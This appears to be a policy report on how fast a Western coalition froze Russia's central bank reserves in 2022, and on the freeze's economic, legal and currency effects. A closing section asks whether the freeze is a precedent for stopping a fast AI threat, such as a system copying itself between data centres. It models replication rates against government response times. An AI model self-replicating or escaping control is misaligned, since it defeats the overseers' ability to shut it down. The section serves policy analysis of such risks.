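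The EU's time of 3:30 a.m. is the hardest to confirm. Civil Today's *EU sanctions against Russia's Central Bank come into force* (2022) says that the ban appeared in the Official Journal in the early hours of Monday, but gives no exact time. The Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2022) omits the ban from its list for February. Any time between midnight and 6 a.m. in Brussels would give a total of 92 to 98 hours, so the figure can be off by only a few hours.

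The American time comes from the White House call with reporters, which began at 7:04 a.m. and which they could report from 7:30.

By these calculations, the Financial Times' figure of 72 hours covers the political agreement but not the legal bans that followed, and the period Fishman put at two days lasted nearly three. The times of the bans matter more for judging how fast the coalition could stop Russia from using its money, because only the bans bound custodians. Britain took 67 hours to turn the leaders' promise into law, as long as the leaders had taken to make it.

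The Council of the EU's *Proposal of the High Representative of the Union* (2022), the draft from the EU's foreign policy chief, is dated Sunday. So at most 27 and a half of the EU's 95 hours passed between the formal proposal and the governments' agreement.

A stricter measure would count the time until governments could check that institutions had complied with the freeze. The EU could not do so before 25 February 2023, a year after the invasion, when it began to require reports on the Bank of Russia's assets.

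### Days or months?

The count could also reasonably start on 21 February, when Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine. EU governments adopted a first package of sanctions in response at 3:51 p.m. on 23 February, about twelve hours before the invasion, according to a Council of the European Union notice.

The first shared warning came earlier still, in American briefings at the end of October 2021, about 120 days before the EU ban. Yellen started calling her counterparts about sanctions after 25 November, at most 95 days before the ban. The EU imposed the ban about 95 hours after the invasion began.

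US officials preferred to count from the invasion. "We were ready, and that's what allowed us to act within days," one of them said on the White House call. By this count, the winter's work explains why the response was quick but was not part of it. People usually measure a fire brigade's response time the same way, leaving out the years its crews spent training. It is also hard to say what governments would have been responding to in November, when Russia had not yet invaded and many Europeans doubted that it would.

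The case for counting in months is that the coalition could not act until somebody had done this work. If officials had started on 24 February, at least some of it would have delayed the sanctions. A similar coalition that starts without preparation will probably need more than four days.

But a count in months has no obvious starting point. The EU ban amended a regulation from July 2014, so the same reasoning could make the response seven and a half years long. The count also includes months of work on other sanctions, when most of the allies had not yet heard of the freeze.

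The EU's second package gives a rough idea of how much time preparation saved. EU leaders agreed on the package during the night after the invasion, and ministers adopted it on Friday 25 February, according to Agence Europe's *EU sanctions Russian President and his Foreign Minister*. That was at most 44 hours after the attack. Officials had worked out most of the package's measures over the winter. The freeze, which the EU had not prepared in the same way, took at least two days longer.

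This comparison of two measures cannot show how much time preparation saved. The freeze benefited from contacts over the winter, but it was also the more serious step, which probably slowed it down.

Both readings are based on the same dates. The fairest short description is that the coalition agreed on the freeze and began to make it law in about four days, after three months of preparing other sanctions together.

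### The same coalition at other speeds

Shagina (2022), in *An unprecedented response to Russia's war in Ukraine*, wrote that the quick action was unexpected, given the EU's "traditional foot-dragging" and its fear of harming itself. The EU's response to the annexation of Crimea in March 2014 shows why observers expected less. The EU imposed its first sanctions, against individuals, on 17 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/330* (2022). It adopted sanctions on whole sectors of the Russian economy 136 days later, on 31 July. Among other things, these restricted Russian access to European capital markets and the supply of technology for deep-water, Arctic and shale oil.

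The 2014 figure also depends on the starting date. On 17 July a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The EU adopted the sectoral sanctions two weeks later, so its governments look much faster if the delay is measured from that event.

In 2022 EU governments adopted the SWIFT ban less than two days after the freeze. They completed two written votes on Russia sanctions on 1 March, at 9 p.m. and 11:52 p.m. Brussels time. One was almost certainly the vote on SWIFT, since the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/346* (2022) bears that date. That puts the ban 137 or 140 hours after the invasion. The banks lost their connection 16 days after the invasion, following a ten-day transition.

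The oil price cap took far longer. It barred companies in coalition countries from shipping, insuring or financing Russian oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. Fishman says it took nearly ten months. The cap took effect on 5 December 2022, nine months and eleven days after the invasion.

A month before that, the EU had a legal framework for the cap but had not set a price, according to KSE Institute's *Action Plan on Strengthening Sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2022). The United States was reportedly discussing a price of about $64 with its partners, after earlier talk of $40 to $50. Meanwhile, Russia kept selling oil and earned $220 billion from its exports in 2022, Fishman writes, almost as much hard currency as the coalition had frozen.

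| Measure | Time taken | Cost to the coalition | Consents needed | Existing legal base | External deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral sanctions, 2014 | 136 days from the EU's first sanctions | Moderate: lost business, possible Russian retaliation | 28 EU governments; the US for its own measures | Not in the EU for whole sectors | None |
| Reserve freeze, 2022 | 4 days to the EU ban | Low at first; long-term risk to the dollar and euro | 27 EU governments; each other country for its own ban | Yes | Markets opening on Monday |
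| SWIFT cut, 2022 | 6 days to adoption, 16 to disconnection | High if it hit energy payments, much lower once governments spared two large banks | 27 EU governments | Yes | None |
| Oil price cap, 2022 | 284 days | Potentially high: dearer oil worldwide | 27 EU governments, and the other G7 members on the same price | Yes, once the EU had amended it | 5 December, which the EU had set itself |

The entries for cost are judgements about what governments feared at the time. Nobody has measured all four on one scale.

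### What explains the differences

All four measures needed the agreement of every EU government, so unanimity, the usual explanation for slow EU sanctions, cannot explain why some took so much longer than others. The same 27 governments approved the freeze overnight but took until December to agree on the level of the oil price cap. Unanimity probably had more effect on what the measures contained, since a government that might have blocked the SWIFT ban could insist on sparing Sberbank.

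The existence of a legal base explains the differences in speed a little better. The EU had to write a new regulation for the 2014 sectoral sanctions, and in 2022 it could amend that one. But drafting cannot have taken most of the 136 days. According to the Financial Times, the United States and Europe disagreed about how to respond to the annexation, which is a more likely cause of the delay. The price cap could also build on the 2014 sanctions, yet it was the slowest of the four.

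Cost is a better explanation for the order of the measures. The freeze had little immediate cost for Europe, whereas a mistake with the price cap could have raised oil prices for everyone. Fishman blames the cap's delay on fear of economic blowback. OMFIF's *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow* (2022), from a think tank that studies central banks, argues that Europe's reluctance to accept a SWIFT ban without exclusions led to the freeze. That is plausible, since Draghi was pushing for action against the Bank of Russia while Italy still opposed removal from SWIFT. But the leaders announced both measures in the same statement, and no participant has said that one was adopted in exchange for the other.

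Cost is hard to use as an explanation, though, because governments can reduce a measure's cost by weakening it, as they did to get the SWIFT ban agreed. Yellen also saw the freeze as potentially costly because she was considering its effect on the dollar over decades.

The deadline also mattered. The SWIFT ban is the best comparison because the leaders promised it together with the freeze, and the same 27 governments imposed both by amending the same sanctions law. But only the freeze had to be in place by Monday. The deadline does not explain the whole difference in speed, because choosing which banks to cut off from SWIFT also took time.

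The price cap had a deadline of 5 December 2022. In June, the EU had decided to ban its companies from insuring and financing shipments of Russian oil from that date, and the cap was an exception to the ban. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure for the adoption of Council Decision and Regulation* (2022) shows that governments started voting on a further amendment on 2 December, most likely the one that set the price. They finished days before the deadline, whereas they had finished the freeze with only hours to spare. The distant deadline gave them time to keep arguing, but they had chosen it because giving up Russian oil was expensive, so its effect is hard to separate from that of cost.

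The table also doesn't account for shock, which may have affected how fast governments acted. A senior State Department official told the Financial Times that the horror of the invasion "really unlocked our ability to take further steps". Fishman notes that hundreds of thousands of Europeans were protesting that week. The downing of Flight 17 may have had a similar effect in 2014. By the time governments were negotiating over the price of oil, the war was more than eight months old.

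The freeze was most likely fast because shocked governments found a measure that would do them little immediate harm and had to finish it by Monday. Four cases can't show how much each of these factors mattered, because there are more possible causes than cases and the causes tend to occur together. The cases are also not independent, since the 2014 sanctions supplied the law for the later ones and many of the same officials worked on them. The cases are more useful for ruling out general claims. The freeze shows that a coalition can act within days even if 27 governments each have a veto, and the price cap shows that having a law to amend does not guarantee speed.

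Choosing only sanctions that governments eventually adopted also makes the coalition look faster than it is. Confiscation of the same reserves would be a fifth case, but governments have not yet adopted it. EU foreign ministers were again raising the possibility in August 2026, four and a half years after the freeze, according to *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (Blackburn, 2026). In a letter, they acknowledged that no solution could place undue financial risk on any one member state.

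In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite by majority vote, which shows that it can reduce the number of governments whose consent it needs. Governments adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) on 12 December, six days before their leaders were due to meet in Brussels. The regulation rests on a treaty article for economic emergencies. Kreilinger (2025), in *The legal workaround to freeze Russian assets and possible repercussions*, calls this a bold move but warns of legal challenges.

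## What the freeze achieved, and what it has cost to maintain

The freeze helped set off a financial panic in Russia, but the panic passed within weeks and the war went on. The freeze's lasting effect has been to deny the Russian state about $300 billion for almost five years. Most of that money is in the EU, where governments have had to vote repeatedly to keep it frozen, defend the freeze in court, and argue with Belgium over lending the money to Ukraine.

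### The panic and the recovery

When Moscow's currency market opened on Monday 28 February, the ruble lost up to 30% of its value against the dollar. The Bank of Russia could no longer sell reserves to stop the fall, so it used the tools it still had. It raised its policy rate, which sets the cost of borrowing throughout the economy, from 9.5% to 20%, so that people would earn more by keeping their savings in rubles. The authorities also brought in capital controls, which limit how people can move money out of a country or its currency:

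- Exporters had to sell 80% of the foreign currency they earned.
- Brokers could not sell Russian securities for foreign owners.
- Russians could not transfer foreign currency to their own accounts abroad.
- From 9 March, people could withdraw at most $10,000 in cash from a foreign currency account.

Guriev, a Russian economist living in exile, wrote that the freeze triggered the panic (Guriev 2022). The invasion and the sanctions on Russia's two largest banks must have contributed, but the timing supports his claim. The ruble fell much less on the Thursday and Friday before the freeze, when the war and the bank sanctions had begun but the Bank of Russia could still sell dollars.

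With access to the reserves, the Bank of Russia could have slowed the ruble's fall and would have had less need for a 20% interest rate, which made borrowing ruinous for many companies. It might not have stopped the fall, since the ruble lost half its value in 2014 even though the bank sold large amounts of foreign currency.

The ruble was weakest around 10 March, when a dollar cost about 120 rubles, up from about 80 before the invasion. *Sanctions were supposed to crush the Russian ruble* (Daniel, 2022) reported that the currency had reached a two-month high by 9 April. At the end of June a dollar cost little more than 50 rubles, the lowest price since 2015. The Bank of Russia had cut its policy rate back to 9.5% on 10 June, 102 days after the emergency increase.

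### Why energy income made up for the reserves

Over any period, the foreign currency that comes into a country's market has to match the foreign currency that people take out of it. In simplified form, for Russia in 2022:

X + R = M + S

Russia gets foreign currency from exports and from the Bank of Russia's sales of its reserves. The country spends that currency on imports, and households and companies save some of it or send it abroad. The freeze cut reserve sales to almost nothing just as frightened Russians were trying to save more foreign currency or move it abroad. There weren't enough dollars to meet demand, so the price of a dollar in rubles shot up.

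Over the next few weeks, the other terms in the equation moved in Russia's favour. Export earnings (X) stayed high because the coalition had exempted energy payments and oil and gas prices were high. The EU was paying about €800 million a day for Russian oil and gas, nearly as much as the Bank of Russia had sold on the first day of the war. Exporters had to sell 80% of their earnings, so most of this money reached the currency market much as reserves would have.

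Capital controls limited how much money left Russia. Imports collapsed, by more than half on some early estimates, because of export controls, blocked payments and the departure of Western companies. Russia was soon earning far more foreign currency than it could spend. The Bank of Russia put the country's 2022 current account surplus, roughly exports minus imports, at about $230 billion. That was about three quarters of the sum the coalition had frozen, although much of the surplus ended up in private hands abroad and did not rebuild the reserves.

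The sanctions on imports helped push up the ruble. Lorenzoni and Werning (2023) explain why in *A Minimalist Model for the Ruble during the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*. When Russians can't buy the foreign goods they want, foreign currency is less useful to them and they turn to domestic goods. The ruble then has to rise until imports from countries that haven't joined the sanctions are cheap enough to attract buyers.

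Itskhoki and Mukhin show in *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate* that two sanctions can do a country the same harm but move its currency in opposite directions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country earns $100 from oil and spends it on 100 units of foreign goods at $1 each. A dollar costs 80 rubles, so each unit costs 80 rubles. Sanctions then halve the amount the country can import, and the ruble price of the scarcer goods rises to 120 per unit.

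| | Before sanctions | Export income halved | Import prices doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars earned | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Price of a unit abroad | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Units imported | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Ruble price of a unit | 120 if scarce, 80 now | 120 | 120 |
| Rubles per dollar | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Export income in rubles | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

In both cases households get half as many imports and the oil income is worth 6,000 rubles, so a government that taxes oil is equally badly off. But the ruble falls by a third when export income is lost and rises by a third when the import price doubles. A freeze of assets works like the loss of export income, because it takes away dollars the country could have spent, while export controls work like the doubled import price. Russia faced both kinds of sanction in 2022, along with a rush into foreign currency that pushed the ruble down further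 at first.

Events in 2023 fit the explanation that energy income had made up for the frozen reserves only while it was exceptionally large compared with imports. Russian imports recovered through new suppliers, energy income dropped, and the current account surplus shrank to about $50 billion. In August the ruble passed 100 to the dollar, and the Bank of Russia raised its policy rate from 8.5% to 12% at an emergency meeting. The government brought back compulsory currency sales for large exporters that October.

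Lorenzoni and Werning conclude that the exchange rate is a poor measure of whether sanctions work, so neither the ruble's crash in early March nor its recovery proved that the freeze had succeeded or failed. Guriev likewise argued in April 2022 that the causes of the rebound were signs of more trouble for Russia's economy.

A better measure is what Russia could have done with the money. With another $300 billion, roughly twice its planned defence budget for 2025, it could have bought more imports, supported the ruble in 2023, and financed larger deficits at lower interest rates. The Council of the EU predicted in the preamble to its December 2025 regulation that Russia would spend any released funds directly on the war. That is a little too simple, because Russia pays its soldiers and most of its arms factories in rubles.

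The freeze failed to stop the war, which some in the White House had hoped it would do. It made the war more expensive for Russia but not unaffordable, since Russia has kept fighting.

### Could a warning have prevented the invasion?

Fishman argues that the coalition wasted its best weapon by using it only after the invasion. If Putin had known that he would lose access to the reserves, he might not have attacked. The usual reply is that a clear threat would have let the Bank of Russia move the money first, leaving nothing to freeze.

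One calculation combines both arguments. A threat deters more if its target thinks it is likely to be carried out and would lose a lot if it were. If p is the likelihood Putin assigns to a freeze and L is the amount the coalition could freeze, his expected loss is p × L. A warning raises p but lowers L, because Russia moves some of the money out of reach.

Suppose that without a warning Putin saw a 10% chance of a freeze of $300 billion, and that a clear warning would have raised the chance to 60% but let Russia move $100 billion first. The expected loss would have risen from $30 billion to $120 billion. With these probabilities, a warning would have strengthened the threat unless Russia moved more than five sixths of the money. Nobody knows what probabilities Putin had in mind, but if he thought a freeze very unlikely, a warning could have strengthened the threat even if Russia had moved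 much of the money.

Russia would also have found it hard to move most of the money. Buying another $100 billion of gold at early 2022 prices would have taken about 1,700 tonnes, nearly half of the world's annual mine production. Purchases on that scale would have raised the price and attracted attention. Renminbi assets are hard to sell in large amounts, and China might not have welcomed so much Russian money. A bank in Dubai could have taken Russia's dollars, but it would have needed access to the American financial system itself. Western intelligence would have seen any large shift in the winter of 2021 as useful evidence that Russia expected severe sanctions.

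But a warning would also have left less to freeze if Putin invaded anyway. In the example, the coalition would have held $200 billion, leaving it less to bargain with and Ukraine less income. And Putin might well have invaded anyway. He could probably have recovered most of the reserves by ending the war, and for almost five years he has chosen not to. This suggests that $300 billion was not decisive to him. It isn't conclusive, since he may doubt that the West would return the money, and withdrawing after heavy losses is harder than never attacking.

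The coalition might have avoided most of the trade-off by making the threat on a Friday evening, with the legal texts ready to take effect before markets opened on Monday. Russia would have had a weekend to back down and little chance to move its money. It could not have sent home an army of more than 150,000 in that time, but it could have publicly promised to begin. If Russia refused, the coalition would have had to freeze the reserves with no invasion under way, which would probably have split the allies, as Singh feared.

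A credible threat to freeze the reserves needed the EU's consent, whether it was made months ahead or over a weekend. Europe had not agreed to join in before the invasion, and Russia apparently did not believe that it would. The lack of European agreement was the main reason nobody made the threat, although secrecy also kept Russia from moving the money first.

### From six-monthly votes to an indefinite freeze

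The EU's ban on transactions with the Bank of Russia was part of its wider economic sanctions, which lapse unless all 27 governments renew them every six months. They renewed them seven times between July 2022 and June 2025. In January 2025 Hungary withheld its consent until a few days before the deadline. If it had refused, Euroclear would have had to start following the Bank of Russia's orders again, unless Belgium or the EU had found another legal way to block them.

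Regulation 2025/2600 of December 2025 removed this danger by separately banning transfers of the Bank of Russia's assets. The regulation is based on Article 122 of the EU treaty, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the assets will stay frozen even if the EU ends its other economic sanctions.

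To use this article, the Council had to present the freeze as economic policy. It argued that Russia would spend released money on the war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights in the EU, seriously damaging Europe's economy. By the preamble's estimate, the war had already left the median member state's annual growth in 2022 and 2023 1.9 percentage points below earlier forecasts, and governments spent more than €365 billion to soften the effects of high energy prices.

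Legal scholars argue in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that the measure is still mainly foreign policy, for which the treaty requires unanimity. They have a good case, since the EU had treated the freeze as foreign policy for almost four years and changed the legal basis when the need for unanimity became a risk. The Council can reply that a measure may have several purposes and that the economic harm it describes is real. Judges will have to decide which purpose is the main one.

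The regulation calls its measures temporary and sets three conditions for ending them:

1. Russia stops its war of aggression.
2. Russia pays Ukraine enough in reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
3. Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties for the EU's economy.

The European Commission must review the regulation by 31 December 2026 and every year after that. The Council can wind the measures down only by amending the regulation on a proposal from the Commission, again by qualified majority. A group of at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can therefore block a release. This makes the freeze more secure, but also harder to offer as a concession in a peace agreement.

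### What the money earns, and who gets it

As Russia's bonds mature, the cash builds up at Euroclear, which invests it. Euroclear's interest income from the sanctioned assets totals €20.7 billion, based on yearly figures from Interfax (2026) up to 2025 and from *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026) for 2026.

| Period | Interest income |
|---|---|
| 2022 | €0.8bn |
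| 2023 | €4.4bn |
| 2024 | €6.9bn |
| 2025 | €5.0bn |
| January–September 2026 | €3.6bn |

The income rose and fell with interest rates. Most of it now goes to the EU as a "windfall contribution" for Ukraine. Belgium collects corporate tax on the income and uses that revenue to support Ukraine too. In the first half of 2026 Euroclear earned €2.3 billion and set aside €1.5 billion for the EU. It has so far paid the EU about €8 billion.

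Maintaining the freeze costs Euroclear much less than this. In the first nine months of 2026, the sanctions and Russia's retaliation cost it €233 million directly and €27 million in lost business, according to ПРАЙМ's *Euroclear заявил о снижении доходов от основной деятельности* (2026). Income from the assets was about fourteen times as large. But the direct costs are rising. Only €38 million of them came in the first quarter, and the rest came after March, when several of the lawsuits were under way.

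In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to recover the money from the income on the frozen assets. The EU's share of Euroclear's earnings has recently been about €3 billion a year. At that rate, it would take almost fifteen years to cover the loan, not counting interest. The lenders therefore need the assets to stay frozen for a long time, which was another reason to stop relying on votes every six months to renew the freeze.

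### The failed loan

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine the cash itself as well as its earnings. The "reparations loan" was to work as follows:

1. Euroclear lends the EU the cash that has built up from Russia's matured bonds.
2. The EU lends it to Ukraine.
3. Ukraine repays the EU only if Russia pays reparations.
4. The Bank of Russia keeps its claim on Euroclear throughout.

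Supporters said the last step made this different from confiscation. Under the legal theory in the preamble to Regulation 2025/2600, the Bank of Russia owns a claim against Euroclear, while the cash on Euroclear's balance sheet belongs to Euroclear itself. On that theory, the EU could borrow the cash without touching Russian property.

Belgium's government feared that it would have to help Euroclear repay the Bank of Russia. The bank's claim is about €185 billion, close to a third of Belgium's yearly economic output, while Euroclear's core capital is about €9.2 billion. If a court ordered repayment, or the sanctions ended early, while the money was in Ukraine, Euroclear could not pay without help. Belgium wanted the other EU members to share any loss without limit, but they were unwilling to promise this.

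At a summit on 18 December 2025, Belgium persuaded the other EU members to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine for 2026 and 2027 instead of using the frozen assets for a loan, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026). Members found it much easier to freeze the money together than to use it, because joining the freeze in February 2022 carried little immediate risk for any of them, while the loan would have put most of the legal and financial risk on Belgium.

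The question of using the frozen assets for Ukraine came back in 2026 because €90 billion will not be enough. Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked in August to reopen the debate, according to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026). In September the Commission was looking for a plan Belgium could accept. One option was to move the Russian accounts at Euroclear and other institutions into a separate entity, according to The Moscow Times' *Еврокомиссия возобновила работу над планом по конфискации российских резервов в пользу Украины* (2026).

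This attempt had also stalled by December. Zelensky asked EU leaders in October for another €70 billion for 2027. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, afterwards told parliament he was certain the Commission would not propose using the assets, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). He had warned other leaders that even talk of taking the money could have legal consequences. In November Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that transferring the assets could bankrupt the company, Москва 24 reported in *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). On 3 December *Вести счеты* (Фенин, 2026), an article in the pro-Kremlin newspaper Izvestia, reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress.

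De Wever and Urbain both had an interest in describing the danger as large, but Euroclear's capital figures support them, at least for any plan without firm guarantees from other governments.

### Lawsuits in Moscow, Brussels and Luxembourg

The Bank of Russia has gone to court over the freeze in Russia, Belgium and the EU, and Euroclear has sued it in return.

| Court | Who sued | Aim | Position |
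|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | Bank of Russia | More than $250 billion in damages from Euroclear | Won in May 2026; Euroclear's appeal failed in July |
| Belgium | Euroclear | To block the Moscow judgment | Reported in June 2026 |
| Brussels commercial court | Bank of Russia | To seize documents at Euroclear | Pleadings in February and March 2027 |
| EU General Court, Luxembourg | Bank of Russia | To annul Regulation 2025/2600 | Case T-150/26, begun in early 2026 |

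The Moscow judgment is for more than the Bank of Russia's entire holdings at Euroclear. Euroclear asked a Belgian court to block it, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). The December 2025 regulation already forbids anyone in the EU to enforce such a judgment, but does not bind courts elsewhere. The Bank of Russia could claim Euroclear's property in Russia, where some of Euroclear's clients' assets are stuck, or seek enforcement in a friendly third country. The rating agency Fitch confirmed the group's AA rating in July 2026 and considered the legal and liquidity risks to Euroclear Bank remote over the following 12 to 18 months.

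The case in Luxembourg threatens the freeze more directly. The Bank of Russia is asking EU judges to annul the indefinite freeze, as Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reports. If the bank won, the money would not be released at once, because the older ban would still apply. But all 27 governments would have to keep renewing that ban, so any one of them could veto it.

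The Bank of Russia is also contesting changes the EU has since made to its rules. In September it challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). In November its lawyers told the Brussels commercial court that "miraculous changes" to a European regulation that summer had answered legal points they had raised earlier. They suspect that Euroclear helped write the changes, and want a bailiff and a computer expert to secure any documents that would prove it. They also asked for a penalty of €500,000 for each day of delay, up to €10 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

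It would not be surprising if Euroclear did advise on the text, because legislators often consult the companies that must apply a law. But such documents could help the Bank of Russia argue that the EU changed the rules during a lawsuit to help one side.

### Immunity and countermeasures

The main legal objection to the freeze itself is sovereign immunity, which gives central bank reserves especially strong protection. A 2004 UN convention on state immunity, not yet in force, bars courts from seizing a central bank's property to satisfy a judgment unless its state consents. Lawyers disagree about whether immunity also covers orders from governments.

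If it does, the coalition has to justify the freeze as a countermeasure against Russia's breach of international law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state meet its obligations, be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the other state complies. The freeze fits these conditions well, because Russia's invasion is a very serious breach and governments can still give the money back.

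Whether governments other than Ukraine's may take countermeasures is less certain, because the International Law Commission left open whether states that are not directly injured may do so. It listed earlier cases in which such states had acted, including the freeze of Iraqi assets after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but considered them too few to establish a rule. Supporters can now add the response of dozens of governments in 2022, though critics can answer that most of these were Western allies, whose joint actions do not by themselves make law for every state.

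The indefinite freeze fits the doctrine of countermeasures less well. Its first two conditions for release, an end to the war and reparations, match what international law requires of Russia. The third depends on the state of the EU's economy. A countermeasure should end once Russia has withdrawn and paid in full, but the third condition would let the EU keep the assets frozen if it still considered Russia an economic danger. The EU may well have included this condition because Article 122 requires an economic reason. If so, the freeze is harder to justify under international law because of a condition meant to secure its basis in EU law.

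### Gold, dollars and euros

Yellen had feared in February 2022 that a freeze would make other central banks less willing to hold dollars. The best evidence that she was right is that central banks have since bought more gold, which a country can keep in its own vaults. The World Gold Council estimates that they bought about 450 tonnes in 2021, about 1,080 in 2022, and more than 1,000 in each of 2023 and 2024.

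The European Central Bank reported in 2025 that countries politically close to China and Russia had raised the share of gold in their reserves more than other countries had since late 2021. Fear of sanctions would explain this pattern. In a survey the bank cited, about two fifths of central banks with gold said they held it partly to protect against geopolitical risk.

But two thirds of them mentioned diversification, and several of the largest buyers had other motives. Poland, the biggest buyer in 2024, had little reason to fear a Western freeze because it was an EU member and one of Ukraine's strongest supporters. Turkey had very high inflation and strong demand for gold at home. Central banks had already been buying gold every year since 2010, and Russia was the largest buyer for much of that time. The invasion also made the world look more dangerous, which would probably have increased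 demand for gold even without a freeze.

The amounts are also small. At 2022 prices, 1,080 tonnes of gold cost a little over $60 billion, about half a percent of the world's foreign exchange reserves. Gold's share of total reserves has grown much faster than purchases of this size would explain, mainly because its price more than doubled between early 2022 and late 2025.

Currency shares have changed less. According to the International Monetary Fund, the dollar made up about 59% of the world's foreign exchange reserves at the end of 2021 and about 58% at the end of 2024. That share had been falling slowly from about 71% since around 2000, so the freeze did not noticeably speed up the decline in those three years. It dropped by another point or two in the first half of 2025, mostly because the dollar lost value against other currencies, which lowers its share even if nobody sells any dollars.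 The euro's share stayed at about 20%.

The renminbi's share fell from 2.8% to 2.2% over the same three years, although China was the obvious refuge for a government that feared Western sanctions. This supports the view that a joint freeze leaves worried central banks with few other places to put their reserves. Euroclear has not seen a mass withdrawal either. The securities in its custody grew from about €37 trillion at the end of 2021 to more than €45 trillion in mid-2026, though rising markets explain part of that growth, and most of its clients are not central banks.

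So far the freeze seems to have done little harm to the dollar and the euro as reserve currencies. The figures can't rule out a slower effect, because central banks change their reserves gradually and many do not publish what they hold. A government that fears sanctions may also keep its dollars for now and put only new savings into gold. Yellen was worried about the dollar's position over decades, and less than five years have passed since the freeze.

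## Whether the freeze is a precedent for joint action against a fast AI threat

A fast AI threat is an AI system whose ability to do grave harm grows or spreads within hours to weeks. For example, it might copy itself between data centres, or thieves might use a stolen system to attack power grids in several countries. There seems to be no published comparison between such a threat and the freeze of Russia's reserves, so the comparison here is this report's own. Writers on AI emergencies have more often looked to wartime alliances, nuclear accidents and the 2008 financial crisis.

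### What such a threat would demand

To stop a fast AI threat, governments would have to notice the system, agree on how dangerous it was, find the computers running it, order their owners to shut it down, and check that they had done so. After ordering the freeze in 2022, the coalition waited a year to check compliance. That delay was tolerable because frozen money does not multiply, but a program that copies itself could multiply in that time.

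If the number of running copies doubles every *d* hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* hours. The table applies this formula to the times from 2022 and to some deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Both doubling times are invented, so the results are an illustration, not a forecast.

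| Hours | What takes this long | Growth if copies double every 12 hours | Growth if they double every three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | California's deadline for reporting an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 48 | EU code's deadline for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 67 | Invasion to leaders' statement, 2022 | 48 times | 1.9 times |
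| 72 | New York's deadline for safety incidents | 64 times | 2 times |
| 95 | Invasion to EU ban, 2022 | 240 times | 2.5 times |
| 120 | EU code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 1,000 times | 3.2 times |

If copies of an AI doubled every three days, a coalition that took about four days to pass its first ban, as the one in 2022 did, would by then face two and a half times as many copies as at the start. It could probably still cope. If they doubled every 12 hours, it would face about 240 times as many, and a plan drawn up on the first day would be badly out of date. Whether four days is fast enough depends mostly on the growth rate, which officials would not know when they started.

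Under the EU's voluntary code, a company can take up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though a frightened company would probably report it sooner. The EU and the United States banned transactions with the Bank of Russia within five days of the invasion.

Partial success would also achieve much less against a spreading AI system. The coalition blocked about half of Russia's reserves, and that half has stayed blocked. Shutting down half the copies of an AI system would set it back by one doubling, which is 12 hours or three days depending on how fast it spreads. Shutting down 90% would set it back by about 40 hours or ten days, after which the remaining copies would have made up the loss.

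Actual growth would slow once the system ran short of suitable computers, and the number of copies is only a rough guide to the harm they could do. The table is also too optimistic in one respect, because it counts time from when the copying starts, not from when officials notice it. Governments knew within minutes that Russia had invaded Ukraine, but a system that spread unnoticed for three days could grow 64-fold before any official began to respond.

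### The order of 12 June 2026

AI's closest parallel to the freeze so far involved one government and one company. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were very good at finding software flaws, which helps people defend computer systems but also attack them. Mythos was open only to selected users, while Fable, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, was on general sale.

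Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. The letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both Fable and Mythos for everybody. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. An AI whose copies double every 12 hours would have increased their number by only half in that time.

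**Legal basis.** The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that from now on it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that this letter cited:

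- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

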